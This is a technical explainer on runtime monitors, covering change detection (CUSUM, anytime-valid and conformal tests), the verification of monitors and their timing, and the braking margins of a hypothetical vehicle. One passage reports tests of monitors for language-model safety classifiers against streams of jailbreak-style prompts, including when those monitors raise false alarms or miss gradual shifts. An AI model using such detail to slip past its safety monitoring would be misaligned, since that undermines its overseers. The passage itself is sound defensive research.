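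Suppose a monitor for the hypothetical vehicle flags 90% of the images in which the detector misses an object. The requirement allows four steps after the onset, so the monitor has five images in which to react. If its misses are independent from one image to the next, the probability that it misses all five is 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000. If whatever hides the first error also hides the next four, the probability is 1 in 10. Both cases are consistent with a score of 90% per image. As with the radar's phantom objects, independence is a poor assumption. To find the real figure, engineers need continuous recordings with a known onset, and they have to count every violation, including those that never trigger an alarm.

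## How quickly can statistics reveal a violation without too many false alarms?

Some safety rules, such as "the error rate stays below 1%", limit how often a system makes errors. No single error can prove a violation of such a rule, and even a series of errors, such as repeated phantom objects on a vehicle's radar, may be due to chance. A monitor therefore has to weigh the evidence from many events.

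Counting errors over a fixed period doesn't avoid the problem. The rule "at most 10 of every 1,000 answers are wrong" is easy to check on a trace, but it differs from a 1% limit on the true error rate. A system with a true error rate of 0.8% would break the counting rule by chance in about 18% of blocks of 1,000 answers.

Statisticians study this problem as **quickest change detection**. Observations follow one distribution until an unknown moment, the onset, and a different one afterwards. The aim is to raise an alarm soon after the onset while keeping false alarms rare.

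### CUSUM and the delay law

The best-known method is **CUSUM** (short for "cumulative sum"), which E. S. Page published in 1954. It keeps a score W, which starts at zero and changes with each observation x:

Wₜ = max(0, Wₜ₋₁) + ln(p₁(xₜ) / p₀(xₜ))

Here p₀ is the probability of the observation before the change and p₁ is its probability afterwards. The monitor raises an alarm when W reaches a threshold. Taking the maximum prevents a long period of good behaviour from lowering W so far that a later alarm is delayed.

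Suppose a system's error rate rises from 1% to 5%. Each error adds ln(0.05/0.01) = 1.609 to the score, and each correct answer subtracts 0.041, so about 39 correct answers cancel one error. The score therefore falls on average at an error rate of 1% and rises at 5%.

The threshold determines how often false alarms occur. Cao (2026), in *The First-Order Value of Free Covariates in Budgeted Risk Monitoring*, proves that with a threshold of ln γ, the mean number of observations between false alarms is at least γ. The errors need not be independent, as long as the probability of an error, given everything observed so far, never exceeds 1%. For γ = 10,000, the threshold is 9.21, which takes at least six errors to reach.

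After the change, the mean delay is approximately

ln(γ) / D, where D = Σ p₁(x) ln(p₁(x) / p₀(x))

D, the **Kullback–Leibler divergence** of the new distribution from the old one, is the average amount each observation adds to the score after the change. In the example, D = 0.05 ln 5 + 0.95 ln(0.95/0.99) ≈ 0.041, and the delay is about 223 observations.

This is a first-order law, meaning its relative error shrinks as γ grows. For finite γ, Cao gives an upper limit on CUSUM's mean delay, and here that limit is 262 observations. Cao also proves that, to first order, no method with similar control of false alarms can achieve a shorter delay than the law gives.

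| Error rate rises from 1% to | D | Delay if γ = 10,000 | Delay if γ = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.144 | 64 | 96 |
| 5% | 0.041 | 223 | 335 |
| 2% | 0.0039 | 2,350 | 3,530 |
| 1.5% | 0.0011 | 8,410 | 12,600 |

Making false alarms a hundred times rarer lengthens the detection delay by only half. But small changes take very long to detect, and halving the size of a small change roughly quadruples the delay. In the last row, with γ = 10,000, the delay is almost as long as the time between false alarms, so an alarm would be weak evidence that the rate had changed.

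The hypothetical vehicle makes ten comparisons a second, so 223 observations take 22 s. Such a test could reveal that the detector has become less reliable, but it could not meet the 0.5 s bound for a single unreported object. Correlated errors in successive frames would probably lengthen the delay.

CUSUM also needs the new error rate in advance. If engineers tune it for 5% and the rate rises to only 2%, the score still falls on average, and only a chance cluster of errors will trigger an alarm. Cao therefore runs several versions, each tuned to a different rate, and averages their evidence.

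### Why a mean delay is not a deadline

When the mean detection delay is 223 observations, many individual delays are longer. The usual definition of mean delay, due to Gary Lorden, uses the worst possible onset time and the worst possible history before it, but still averages over the observations that follow.

A requirement with a deadline needs a different criterion. It fixes a window of m observations and limits the probability of a missed detection:

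Pr(no alarm within m observations of the onset) ≤ β

A separate limit applies to false alarms. Unlike aviation's integrity risk, β assumes that the violation has occurred.

For CUSUM, β is at most the probability of seeing too few errors to guarantee an alarm. In the example, CUSUM is certain to raise an alarm within 500 observations if at least 19 of them are errors, since 19 × 1.609 − 481 × 0.041 is above the threshold of 9.21. If errors are independent and the new rate is 5%, the probability of fewer than 19 is about 9%. For 1,000 observations, 31 errors are enough, and the probability of fewer is about 0.1%. By this calculation, engineers who want to detect 99.9% of such changes in time should allow more than four times the mean delay.

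### Limiting the chance of any false alarm

A CUSUM monitor that runs long enough will raise a false alarm. An **anytime-valid** test instead limits the probability of ever raising one to a chosen level α.

These tests measure evidence as the wealth of an imaginary gambler, who starts with 1 and bets that the rule is false. The bets are fair or unfavourable while the rule holds, so the gambler's expected wealth never rises. The probability that the wealth ever reaches 1/α is then at most α, a result known as Ville's inequality (1939). For α = 5%, the monitor raises an alarm when the wealth reaches 20.

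For the rule about error rates, each error could multiply the gambler's wealth by 5 and each correct answer by 0.95/0.99, or about 0.96. At an error rate of exactly 1%, the average multiplier is 0.01 × 5 + 0.99 × 0.96 = 1, so the bet is fair. CUSUM adds the logarithms of these same multipliers to a running total, but this test doesn't reset at zero as CUSUM does, so losses can build up. After 10,000 observations at a 1% error rate, the gambler typically needs about 6,000 observations at a 5% error rate to recover the losses.

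Liu, Prinster and Orabona (2026), in *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times*, avoid most of this loss by dividing the initial wealth among many gamblers, with one starting at each step. The gambler who starts just after the onset has no earlier losses. The shares must add up to one, so later gamblers receive smaller shares and need more evidence to reach the threshold. The delay therefore grows with the logarithm of the onset time rather than in proportion to it.

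Liu and colleagues prove that the worst-case detection delay of any anytime-valid test grows at least logarithmically with the onset time. For every large t, some onset between t and 2t leads to a mean delay of order at least ln(t/α)/D, even if both distributions are known. In the example, with α = 5%, this expression is about 240 observations for t = 1,000 and 407 for t = 1,000,000. CUSUM's worst-case delay does not depend on the onset time because CUSUM allows a steady rate of false alarms.

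### Conformal martingales

The tests so far require knowing whether each answer was right. **Conformal test martingales** can also detect a change in the inputs, using the ranking argument behind conformal prediction of single runs. The monitor gives each input a score, such as the uncertainty of a classifier's answer, and ranks that score among reference scores from normal operation. If nothing has changed, every rank is equally likely. The gambler bets that the ranks will be unusually high or low.

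Standard versions add each new score to the reference set. After a change, the set fills with scores from after the change, so later ones no longer look unusual. Keeping the set fixed prevents this but makes the ranks depend on one another. For example, if the reference set contains too few high scores by chance, too many later scores will rank near the top.

Kuang and Xia (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales*, calculate this dependence exactly. The n reference scores divide the number line into n + 1 gaps. If Nⱼ earlier observations fell into gap j, observation t falls there with probability (1 + Nⱼ)/(n + t), and bets based on these probabilities remain fair. With nine reference scores, the first observation has a 1 in 10 chance of landing in the top gap. If it does, the second has a 2 in 11 chance of landing there.

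Kuang and Xia tested the method on CIFAR-10-C, a set of small photographs with 15 kinds of corruption. All the monitored images were severely corrupted from the start, and α was 5%. The table shows how many images each method needed to detect 80% of the shifts.

| Method | 20 reference images | 50 reference images |
|---|---|---|
| Kuang and Xia, fixed reference set | 28 | 20 |
| Standard martingale, growing reference set | 176 | 40 |
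| Earlier method, fixed reference set | more than 5,000 | 94 |

They also prove a limit on the delay that holds with high probability. Let Δ be the probability that a new score exceeds a reference score, minus one half. For a change at the first observation, there is a constant C such that

Pr(alarm within C·r observations) ≥ 1 − β, where r = (1/Δ²) ln(e / (αβ|Δ|))

provided the reference set also has at least C·r scores. This is a guarantee for a fixed window, and because β appears inside a logarithm, making missed detections much rarer lengthens the window only moderately. But the constants in the proof are very large. With α and β both at 5%, they give a window of about 24,500 observations even for the largest possible Δ. The theorem shows how the window depends on the size of the change, but an engineer who needs an actual deadline would have to find it by testing.

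A small reference set also limits what any such test can detect. Suppose scores follow a bell curve and shift by a tenth of a standard deviation. With 100 reference scores and α = 5%, no test that works for every distribution has more than about a 26% chance of ever detecting the shift. More monitoring can't raise this limit because it adds data only about the new distribution, not the old one.

The choice of bet also affects which changes a test can detect. Kuang and Xia's main test almost never detected a change that made scores 50% more spread out without moving their average, even after 1,000 observations. A version that compared the extremes with the middle detected it almost every time.

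In the photograph tests, the shift was present from the start. Liu and colleagues used a more realistic setup, with a normal period before the shift. For scores that shifted by one standard deviation, the earlier fixed-reference method had a median delay of 24 observations when the shift came immediately and 216 when it came after 4,000 normal observations. In the latter case, their own method detected 90% of shifts within 72 observations, compared with 245 for the earlier method. On larger photographs, with 1,000 reference images and 8,000 clean images before the corruption, the median delay was 51 images for their method and 245 for the earlier one.

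### Monitoring learned barrier certificates

Betting can also test a claim about how a physical system moves. A **barrier certificate** is a function B of the system's state that is never negative, is at least 1 outside the safe set, and does not increase on average from one step to the next. If all three conditions hold, the probability of ever leaving the safe set is at most the starting value of B. For example, if B starts at 0.02, that probability is at most 2%.

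When engineers learn B from data, the third condition may fail in some states or stop holding when the environment changes. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* tests that condition during each run. After every step, the monitor multiplies its wealth by 1 + λ(B_new − B_old). It sets λ, the size of the bet, based on earlier steps in the run, making it larger when B has recently been rising.

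The main tests used 1,000 starting states and 1,000 simulated runs from each, with the false-alarm limit α set at 5%. For two valid certificates, the highest false-alarm rate from any starting state was 0.9%. For two invalid ones, the alarm rate exceeded 5% from about 80% of the starting states and stayed within the limit from the rest.

The limit α applies to each run separately, so a fleet that makes thousands of runs could still have many false alarms. To keep the chance of any false alarm in 100 runs below 5%, engineers could set α to 0.05% for each run. The wealth would then have to reach 2,000 instead of 20 to trigger an alarm.

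In another test, a robot arm with a learned controller made 180 runs with faults such as rotated movement commands or a constant push. The arm left its permitted workspace in 83 runs without intervention and in 19 when it stopped at the first alarm. The 19-run result used a lower alarm threshold early in each run, which raised the guaranteed limit on false alarms from 10% to about 27%. With the standard threshold, the arm left in 40 runs. Some exits took only 35 to 39 steps, too few for the monitor to gather enough evidence.

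An alarm from this monitor is evidence that the certificate is invalid and does not predict an accident. In one simulated system with an invalid certificate, 47% of runs raised an alarm, but none left the safe set.

### Late, scarce and missing labels

To measure an error rate, a monitor needs labels that mark each answer as right or wrong. If every label arrives a fixed time after the answer, that time is added to the detection delay. A service that gives 1,000 answers a day produces 223 observations in about five hours, but if the labels take a week to arrive, the alarm will also take about a week.

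Labels that arrive at different speeds can also bias the test. A bank learns a loan has failed as soon as the borrower defaults, but it can't be sure a loan is good until the last payment. If the bank counts labels as they arrive, failures appear first and the error rate looks too high.

**Scarce labels.** If staff check a random 1% of answers, collecting 223 labels takes 22,300 answers. It is faster to check few answers in normal operation and all of them once errors become suspicious. Cao derives a lower limit on the delay for any rule that decides what to check from past labels alone:

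ln(γ)/D + 1/b

Here b is the share of answers that staff check in normal operation. The second term is the wait for the first label after the change. With b = 1%, the example gives 223 + 100 = 323 answers. Nobody knows whether any rule can achieve this limit.

A monitor can detect a violation sooner by watching the inputs, which it can observe without labels, and requesting labels when the inputs change. Cao tested this on US census data, using models trained on Californians and then applied to people in other states. When a model was less accurate in the new state, rules that used only past labels took 3.4 to 19.5 times as long to raise an alarm as the method that watched the inputs.

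The input-triggered rule did badly when Cao made the model's errors more frequent without changing the inputs. In one such test, with 1% of cases labelled, it missed the change in 153 of 500 runs of 200,000 cases each. A rule based on past labels detected the change in every run, after 4,906 cases on average. A combination of the two rules also detected it in every run but took about twice as long.

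In *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026) use a second model to supply missing labels. They estimate the error rate from these synthetic labels, then use a few true labels to correct the second model's bias. This correction keeps the false-alarm guarantee valid no matter how poor the second model is.

In the tests, each step provided one true label and 15 unlabelled inputs. The probability of any false alarm could be as high as 25%, which is a loose limit for a safety monitor.

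| Test | True risk passes the limit | Alarm with synthetic labels | Alarm with true labels only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifier, increasing noise | step 600 | about step 760 | about step 800 |
| Language model, harder questions | step 280 | about step 500 | about step 530 |

A third method, which used no true labels, raised no alarm during the image test. The synthetic labels saved 30 to 40 steps, a modest gain.

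These tests define risk as the average since deployment began, so a violation starts only when that average passes the limit, and detection delay is counted from then. The questions for the language model became harder at step 200, but the average did not pass the limit until step 280. This gap is larger when the system has a longer record of good behaviour. If a system has an error rate of 1% for its first 10,000 answers and 5% afterwards, its average passes a limit of 2% only after about 3,333 more answers.

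Safety classifiers flag harmful prompts to language models, but their operators often have no labels while the system runs. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) monitored the classifiers' scores instead. Each of 800 test streams had 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 of another kind, such as paraphrased harmful requests or known attempts to bypass safeguards. The monitor compared the latest 100 or 200 scores with an earlier sample and raised an alarm when the two distributions differed by more than a threshold.

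All 800 streams eventually caused an alarm, but in 106 the alarm came before the shift or a parallel stream of harmless prompts also caused one. In the other 694, the mean delay after the shift was 40 prompts with the shorter window and 46 with the longer one. The mean delay varied from about 24 to 94 prompts across combinations of classifier and shift. Between 2.0% and 9.5% of the harmless streams caused a false alarm, depending on the classifier.

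These delays are probably optimistic because most of the shifted prompts were harmful and the earlier ones were not, so a working classifier should score the two groups differently. Leong points out that the tests measure detection of a change in scores, not of a loss of accuracy.

The shift was also abrupt. In a separate simulation, only a small share of the traffic changed. To detect at least 80% of the shifts, the window method needed 20% of the traffic to change, while CUSUM needed only 4% and took about 930 prompts. When 12% of the traffic changed, CUSUM took an average of 88 prompts to detect the shift. The window method detected only 55% of those shifts, after an average of 1,421 prompts.

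### Changes that do no harm

As with unfamiliar images, a shift in the inputs does not always lead to more errors. In Cao's census data, the inputs from Washington, DC and South Dakota differ from California's by similar amounts. The model's error rate was 17.1% in California, 14.9% in DC and 27.8% in South Dakota.

*WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) runs two tests side by side to separate these cases. The first uses only the inputs. When it detects a shift, the second test, which uses labels, gives more weight to reference cases that resemble the new inputs. The second test then raises an alarm only if the model's errors are still unusual for such inputs. For example, if a hospital starts to see younger patients and the training data included many young people, WATCH should adapt without raising an alarm. If only the second test raises an alarm, the likely cause is a change in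 how inputs relate to outcomes, such as one caused by a new strain of an infection.

In a test on medical spending data, a shift in the population made the model's prediction ranges more reliable. A standard conformal martingale raised an alarm anyway, but WATCH did not. Prinster and colleagues then tested harmful changes on three datasets, with 200 repetitions each. The table compares WATCH's mean delay, in observations, with that of an earlier method that tracks the model's errors directly.

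| Dataset | WATCH, at most 1% chance of any false alarm | Direct tracking, same limit | WATCH, 20,000 observations between false alarms | Direct tracking, same limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical spending | 116 | 537 | 102 | 111 |
| Bike sharing | 190 | 603 | 156 | 154 |
| Superconductors | 173 | 803 | 143 | 193 |

Standard martingales were about as fast as WATCH on these harmful changes, so WATCH's ability to adapt barely slowed detection. The advantage over direct tracking is large under the anytime-valid limit on false alarms, and small or absent under the limit on their average frequency.

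WATCH's false-alarm guarantee assumes that the weights are correct, but in practice another model estimates them. Prinster and colleagues have also corrected the theory, whose earlier versions left out the assumption that an observation may depend on which values came before it but not on their order. They report that the correction does not affect the experiments.

Harmless changes can lead to a lot of labelling even when they cause no alarm. Cao's input-triggered rule bases its alarms only on labels, so a shift in the inputs alone can't set one off. But after the harmless move to DC, the rule requested labels for more than 99% of cases, because its budget limits labelling only while the inputs look normal.

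Ordinary variety in traffic has a similar effect on monitors that work without labels. When Leong mixed harmless prompts from several sources, including code, creative writing and long conversations, the false-alarm rate for one classifier rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Leong recommends using representative traffic to set the threshold, which requires operators to know in advance what harmless traffic will look like.

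## How can the detection bound itself be verified?

A manufacturer that promises an alarm within 0.5 s of every unreported object makes three claims, any of which can be false while the other two are true.

| Claim | Example of a failure in the vehicle | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| The monitor implements its rule | The program resets its count of disagreements at the wrong moment | A check of the design and of the code |
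| The alarm arrives in time | Another program keeps the processor busy | Limits on sampling gaps, execution time and transmission |
| The observations reflect the world | The radar does not register a cardboard crate | Tests under the conditions of use |

All three also assume that the rule is the right one. Scott, Perez and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)*, call checking this assumption "validation" and reserve "verification" for checking that the code implements the rule. If the rule measures the delay from the wrong event, verified code still gives the wrong delay.

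### Deriving the timing bound

Damera and Baras (2026), in *A SysML v2 Domain Library for ROS 2 Robot Architectures*, prove the bound δ + h + η, introduced earlier, for a monitor that checks a robot's running software against its design. The proof has five premises:

- The monitor is already sampling when the violation starts, at time a.
- Samples are never more than h apart.
- If nothing relevant has changed for a time δ before a sample, the sample is exact.
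- The monitor reports its verdict within η of the sample.
- The violation continues unchanged through the first sample taken at or after a + δ.

That sample is taken no later than a + δ + h. Nothing relevant changed during the interval δ before it, so the sample is exact and shows the violation. The report follows within η.

Suppose the hypothetical vehicle has a cheaper radar that takes 0.2 s to register a new object, twice as long as before. Then δ is 0.2 s, h is 0.1 s and η is 0.05 s. A monitor that acts on a single disagreement raises its alarm within 0.35 s, which meets the 0.5 s bound. If it waits for three disagreements in a row, the two extra comparisons bring the total to 0.55 s, which exceeds the bound.

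The violation may have to last δ + h, or 0.3 s, because the first useful sample can come that late. If the crate leaves after 0.25 s, the bound does not guarantee detection.

Suppose the detector flickers, reporting a crate in only every third frame. The crate then goes unreported for only 0.2 s at a time, so the proof's last premise can fail. A monitor that acts on a single disagreement may still raise an alarm, but the proof no longer guarantees it. A monitor that waits for three disagreements in a row will never raise an alarm.

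Losing one sample doubles the gap between samples to 0.2 s and raises the single-disagreement bound to 0.45 s. Losing two in a row raises the bound to 0.55 s. The engineers therefore need evidence that the vehicle never loses two consecutive samples.

If the vehicle's computer restarts in traffic and the monitor is off for 8 s, a crate that arrives at the beginning of the restart goes undetected for at least 8 s. The formula for the detection bound does not apply, because the monitor is not sampling when the crate arrives.

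The robot experiment did not test the delay either. Damera and Baras changed a laser scanner's driver code in three ways and launched the robot's software once for each change. The monitor reported each change from its first cycle and named the component and data channel involved. But each change was present before the monitor started, so these runs show that it can identify departures from the design but don't show how soon it reports a new one. δ also depends on how quickly the robot's communication software registers a change, which engineers would have to establish separately.

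A missing response to a query does not prove that a component is absent, so the monitor's theory allows the verdict "unknown". One observation of an unexpected component proves a violation, but proving that a required component is missing takes a complete observation.

### Model checking the monitor and the system together

To check a monitor's design, engineers can combine a model of it with a model of the system it observes. A model checker then examines every run of the combination. Bozzano and colleagues write the condition as

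D ⊗ P ⊨ φ

where D is the monitor, P is the system, φ is the alarm requirement and ⊗ means that the two run together. The symbol ⊨ means that every run satisfies the requirement.

For the vehicle, P would be the model described earlier, with an unrestricted detector and a limit on the radar's errors. If a run breaks the requirement, the model checker returns that run as a counterexample. For a monitor that waits for three disagreements, the counterexample could be a run in which a crate crosses the lane in a single step.

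A system can meet a detection bound proved in steps and still miss its deadline in seconds. Suppose a crate appears just after row 119 of the trace, so row 120 is the first to count it as unreported. The slower radar registers it in time for row 122. The three disagreements fall in rows 122, 123 and 124, so the alarm comes four steps after row 120, which satisfies the requirement with d = 4. Those steps take 0.4 s, but almost 0.1 s passed before row 120 and reporting takes another 0.05 s, so the real delay is nearly 0.55 s.

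The engineers should subtract the reporting time before choosing d. That leaves 0.45 s, enough for only three steps, and the design would then fail model checking.

The monitor must also be deterministic, with one starting state and exactly one next state for each event. If its model had no next state for some event, the combination would contain no runs with that event. The model checker would never examine those runs, so the proof could succeed even if the bound failed in them.

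Standard model checkers such as nuXmv can handle requirements in plain LTL, but requirements that use the knowledge operator K generally need a specialised checker, such as MCK.

### Building a correct monitor automatically

Engineers can also generate the monitor from the system model. The algorithm by Bozzano and colleagues tracks every state that the system could be in, given the observations so far:

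1. Start with the set of all possible initial states.
2. Add every state that the system could reach through invisible events.
3. For each visible event that could come next, find the set of states in which the system could then be.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for each new set until no new sets appear.
5. Turn the alarm on in a set only if the alarm condition holds in every state in it.

The sets become the states of the monitor. The table shows the method applied to system A from earlier, in which an invisible error accompanies one p, another p follows, and r then repeats forever.

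| Observations so far | What may have happened | Alarm |
|---|---|---|
| p | No error, or an error at this step | off |
| p, p or any longer series of p's | No error, an error at this step, or an error one step ago | off |
| One or more r's after the p's | An error at least two steps ago | on |

An alarm about the last d steps requires an extra variable in the system model that records whether the condition held during those steps. Bozzano and colleagues prove that the resulting monitor is correct and maximal, so it detects every violation that can be inferred from the observations in time. If the system is diagnosable for the chosen bound, the monitor detects all violations.

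The amount of computation depends mainly on the number of sets. A model with n states has 2ⁿ subsets, although the algorithm builds only those that some series of observations can produce.

In a project funded by the European Space Agency, Thales Alenia Space applied the method to a case study based on the ExoMars Trace Gas Orbiter, a Mars satellite. The model had 11 components, 10 faults and 90 bits of variables, enough for about 10²⁷ combinations of values. The generated monitor had only 754 states, and a model checker confirmed that it was correct. Most faults were not diagnosable in every run, so the engineers required alarms only where the observations revealed the fault.

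A second project adapted the case study to include the timing of fault propagation, with a monitor that sampled the sensors periodically. The project covered three faults in each of two redundant units that measure the spacecraft's motion, and its monitor had 2,413 states. Both projects used the finite-delay pattern, which sets no deadline. They show that the method can work on an industrial model, but not that the satellite's alarms would meet a fixed bound.

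### Verifying the monitor's code

Even if a monitor's design is correct, its code may contain errors. Engineers at NASA write monitors for experimental drones and rovers in Copilot, a language that describes how streams of values change over time. A compiler translates each monitor into C. Scott and colleagues built a program that proves, for each translation, that the C code behaves like the Copilot version.

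The proof first shows that the two versions start in matching states. It then shows that if they match before a step and receive the same inputs, they call the same alarm functions with the same values and still match afterwards. By induction, they agree for every series of inputs. The proof also shows that the C code cannot crash or, in another mode, that both versions crash on exactly the same inputs.

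While developing the verifier, Scott and colleagues found several bugs in Copilot, including unsafe memory use. In one, the C code gave the sign of zero as 1, where the Copilot language defines it as 0. A monitor that relied on the sign function could have raised an alarm at the wrong time. According to *Monitoring Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020), earlier proofs for Copilot showed only that various arithmetic errors were absent.

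The new proofs also have limits:

- For decimal arithmetic, they show that both versions apply the same operations in the same order. They don't show that rounding errors are small enough for the safety rule.
- The verifier analyses code compiled without optimisation. Users who optimise the final version have to trust the compiler.
- Users write the functions that respond to an alarm, and the proof assumes that these functions do not corrupt the monitor's memory.

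NASA's Langley Research Center flew drones with verified monitors that warned of dangerous mode changes, such as a switch to autopilot without a GPS signal, before they happened. The case for flying the monitors combined the proof about their code with randomised tests of its running time and memory use, so the evidence that they ran in bounded time was empirical.

### Worst-case execution time

Copilot's documentation says the generated code runs in constant memory and time. The code contains no loops or recursion, so the work in each step is bounded. Converting that bound to seconds requires information about the processor, and the user's alarm functions add more time.

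A program's **worst-case execution time** is the longest it can take over all inputs and all paths through the code. The monitors in *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* averaged 2.0 microseconds per event in one set of tests, but this average does not show how long the slowest event could take.

*ESBMC* (2026), a survey about a software verification tool, names AbsInt's aiT as a current tool for timing analysis. aiT combines program analysis with a model of the hardware's timing. It is separate from tools that check what a program does, so engineers need one analysis for the alarm's logic and another for its timing.

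Loops are a common difficulty because the analysis needs to know the maximum number of times each one can repeat. *CrossCheck II* (Dall'Olio, 2026) describes a compiler plugin that tries to find these limits automatically. It looks for a quantity that is at least 1 whenever an iteration starts and falls by at least 1 during the iteration. The number of iterations then cannot exceed the quantity's starting value.

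Suppose the vehicle's monitor examines up to 64 radar returns in a loop, with i counting those already examined. 64 − i starts at 64 and falls by 1 on each iteration, so the loop runs at most 64 times. If the test at the top takes 2 units and the body takes 10, the whole loop takes at most 64 × 12 + 2 = 770 units. The last 2 units account for the test that ends the loop.

The plugin rejects a real-time function if it allocates memory or contains a loop with no known limit. In tests on 29 benchmark programs without human annotations, it found limits for 142 of 220 loops. It also produced certificates for 161 of the 165 functions whose cost it could limit, and a separate checker accepted all of them. A computer-checked proof shows that the checker accepts only valid cost limits, so nobody has to trust the analysis that found a certified limit. The translation from C or C++ into the certificate's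 own program still needs separate evidence.

These limits are in abstract units, not seconds, and they can be too high. For one sorting program, the plugin counted each of 511 function calls as merging the full list, even though most calls handle a small part of it.

Execution time is only one part of η. If the monitor needs at most 5 ms on the processor but a more urgent program can run first for 60 ms, the monitor can exceed the vehicle's 50 ms allowance for reporting. The engineers have to analyse all the programs that share the processor, as well as the time needed to transmit the alarm.

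### Checking that the observations reflect the world

The proofs above take the monitor's inputs as given, but the accuracy of those inputs depends on the sensors and the learned components that process their data. Zheng and colleagues recommend documenting each component's assumptions about sensor quality, operating conditions and delay. A component should also report when an assumption fails or its uncertainty becomes too great. Otherwise the monitor may treat an unreliable output as accurate.

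A monitor can check some assumptions during operation. The ModelPlex tool generates verified components that compare the environment with the model used in the proof. Such a check could reveal that an obstacle moves faster than the model allows, but only if the sensors detect it.

Where no adequate model exists, engineers have to rely on statistics. *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (Bensalem, Cheng et al., 2023) argues that a deterministic guarantee is infeasible in practice because the environment is too uncertain. It proposes statistical guarantees, which bound the error probability with a stated level of confidence. This probability depends on the **operational profile**, or how often each input occurs in use. For example, a detector that fails only in snow has a higher error rate in Norway than in Singapore.

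Testing can pursue two goals that call for different samples. The first is to find failures. In *Toward Runtime Assurance of Complex Systems with AI Components*, He, Schumann and Yu tested a neural network that steers a taxiing aircraft along the centre of a runway. Their software chose simulations near the boundary between safe and unsafe behaviour, where each run was most informative. Almost no runs succeeded with a permitted deviation of 30 feet. About half succeeded at 40 feet, and runs that started left of the centre line did much better than those that started right of it.

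Results like these help engineers set a monitor's thresholds and improve the training data. They do not measure the failure rate in service, because the software was designed to select difficult cases. The monitor in that design typically runs once or ten times a second. At one check a second, the gap between checks alone would exceed the vehicle's 0.5 s allowance.

### How many violations a test needs

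The second goal is to estimate how often the monitor misses a violation. This requires independent trials drawn from deployment conditions. Each trial is one violation, and an alarm after the deadline counts as a miss.

If the true miss rate is p, the probability of seeing no misses in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

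After 100 violations without a miss, engineers can claim a miss rate below about 3%. To claim a rate below one in ten million, they need about 30 million violations without a miss, or about 47 million with one miss.

If the vehicle's detector misses an object once every 100 hours of driving, collecting 30 million such violations would take 3 billion hours. A fleet of 10,000 vehicles driving day and night would need about 34 years.

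The target may be less strict if it limits undetected violations per hour rather than the share of violations missed. Suppose the limit is one undetected violation in ten million hours, and violations occur once in 1,000 hours. The monitor can then miss one violation in 10,000, and demonstrating that it meets this limit takes about 30,000 violations. Collecting them in ordinary driving would still take 30 million hours.

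Engineers can save most of this time by causing violations deliberately, for example by placing crates on a test track and suppressing the detector's reports. But the crates that a detector misses on its own may be dark, small or partly hidden, and these may also be harder for the radar to detect. A test with clearly visible crates would then underestimate the miss rate, however many trials it included.

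Recording more frames does not solve the problem either, because errors in successive images are not independent. A thousand images of one crate are close to a single trial. The test also needs a record of the crate's arrival that does not depend on the vehicle's sensors. Without it, nobody would notice the violations that both the radar and the detector missed.

A proof can simplify such tests. If the engineers have proved that the alarm follows in time whenever the radar registers the object within 0.2 s, they only need to test how often the radar fails to register it in that time. They still need about 30 million trials to show that the failure rate is below one in ten million, but each trial can measure the radar alone. The trials must use objects like those the detector misses.

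Updates to the learned component weaken the evidence further. Bensalem and colleagues describe the development of learned components as iterative and aimed at continuous improvement. A retrained detector may miss fewer objects than before but miss different ones, which the radar may be worse at registering. The earlier trials then no longer represent the violations the monitor will face, even if the monitor's own code has not changed.

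## When does timely detection prevent harm, and when does it not?

The hypothetical vehicle can meet its detection requirement and still hit a crate, because the requirement does not cover the brakes or the distance to the crate.

| | Guarantee of detection | Guarantee of prevention |
|---|---|---|
| Promise | An alarm follows every violation within the bound | No violation occurs |
| Observations | Reveal the violation by the deadline | Reveal the danger before the violation |
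| Control | None, apart from the alarm | An action that can still avert the violation |
| Time | Enough to recognise the violation | Enough to recognise the danger and for the action to work |

Each guarantee applies to a particular rule, and a system usually has several. When the detector misses the crate, it breaks the rule "every object in the lane gets reported", and nothing done afterwards can undo that. But the vehicle has not yet broken the rule "never hit anything", so an alarm about the first rule can serve as a warning for the second.

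Cassar (2018), in *Developing Theoretical Foundations for Runtime Enforcement*, distinguishes monitors that only flag a violation from those that respond to it. In runtime adaptation, the monitor may let the violation happen and then limit its effects. In enforcement, it acts beforehand to prevent the violation. Emergency braking after the missed crate is adaptation, because the crate has already been missed, but it also enforces the rule against collisions by acting before one happens.

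### The distance needed to stop

Suppose the vehicle is travelling at 15 m/s and the alarm comes after the full 0.5 s. The brakes take 0.3 s to engage, which is 0.1 s longer than in the earlier example, and then slow the vehicle by 6 m/s every second. The vehicle covers 7.5 m before the alarm, another 4.5 m before the brakes engage and 15²/(2 × 6) = 18.75 m while braking, so it needs 30.75 m to stop.

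| Object appears at | Latest alarm that avoids a collision | Result with an alarm at 0.5 s |
|---|---|---|
| 40 m | 1.12 s | Stops 9.25 m short |
| 25 m | 0.12 s | Hits the object at 8.3 m/s |
| 20 m | None | Hits the object at 11.4 m/s |

The monitor meets its detection requirement in all three cases. A better monitor would not help at 25 m, because the radar takes 0.1 s to register an object and reporting takes another 0.05 s. Driving more slowly would help, because at 13 m/s (47 km/h) the vehicle needs only 24.5 m to stop, even with the same delays.

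The late alarm at 25 m still reduces the harm. Without braking, the vehicle would hit the object at 15 m/s. Braking slows it to 8.3 m/s before impact, which removes about 69% of the impact energy because that energy grows with the square of the speed.

Comparing the response time with the time to collision can be misleading. When the object appears at 40 m, detection and reaction take 3.3 s in total, including 2.5 s of braking, but at constant speed the vehicle would reach the object after 2.67 s. An engineer who used 2.67 s as the fault-tolerant time interval in ISO 26262 would wrongly conclude that the response was too slow. In fact, the vehicle slows down as it brakes and stops before reaching the object. The alarm has to come before the **point of no return**, the last moment at which it can still avert the harm. Here that is 1.12 s after the object appears.

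### What a monitor can block, delay or replace

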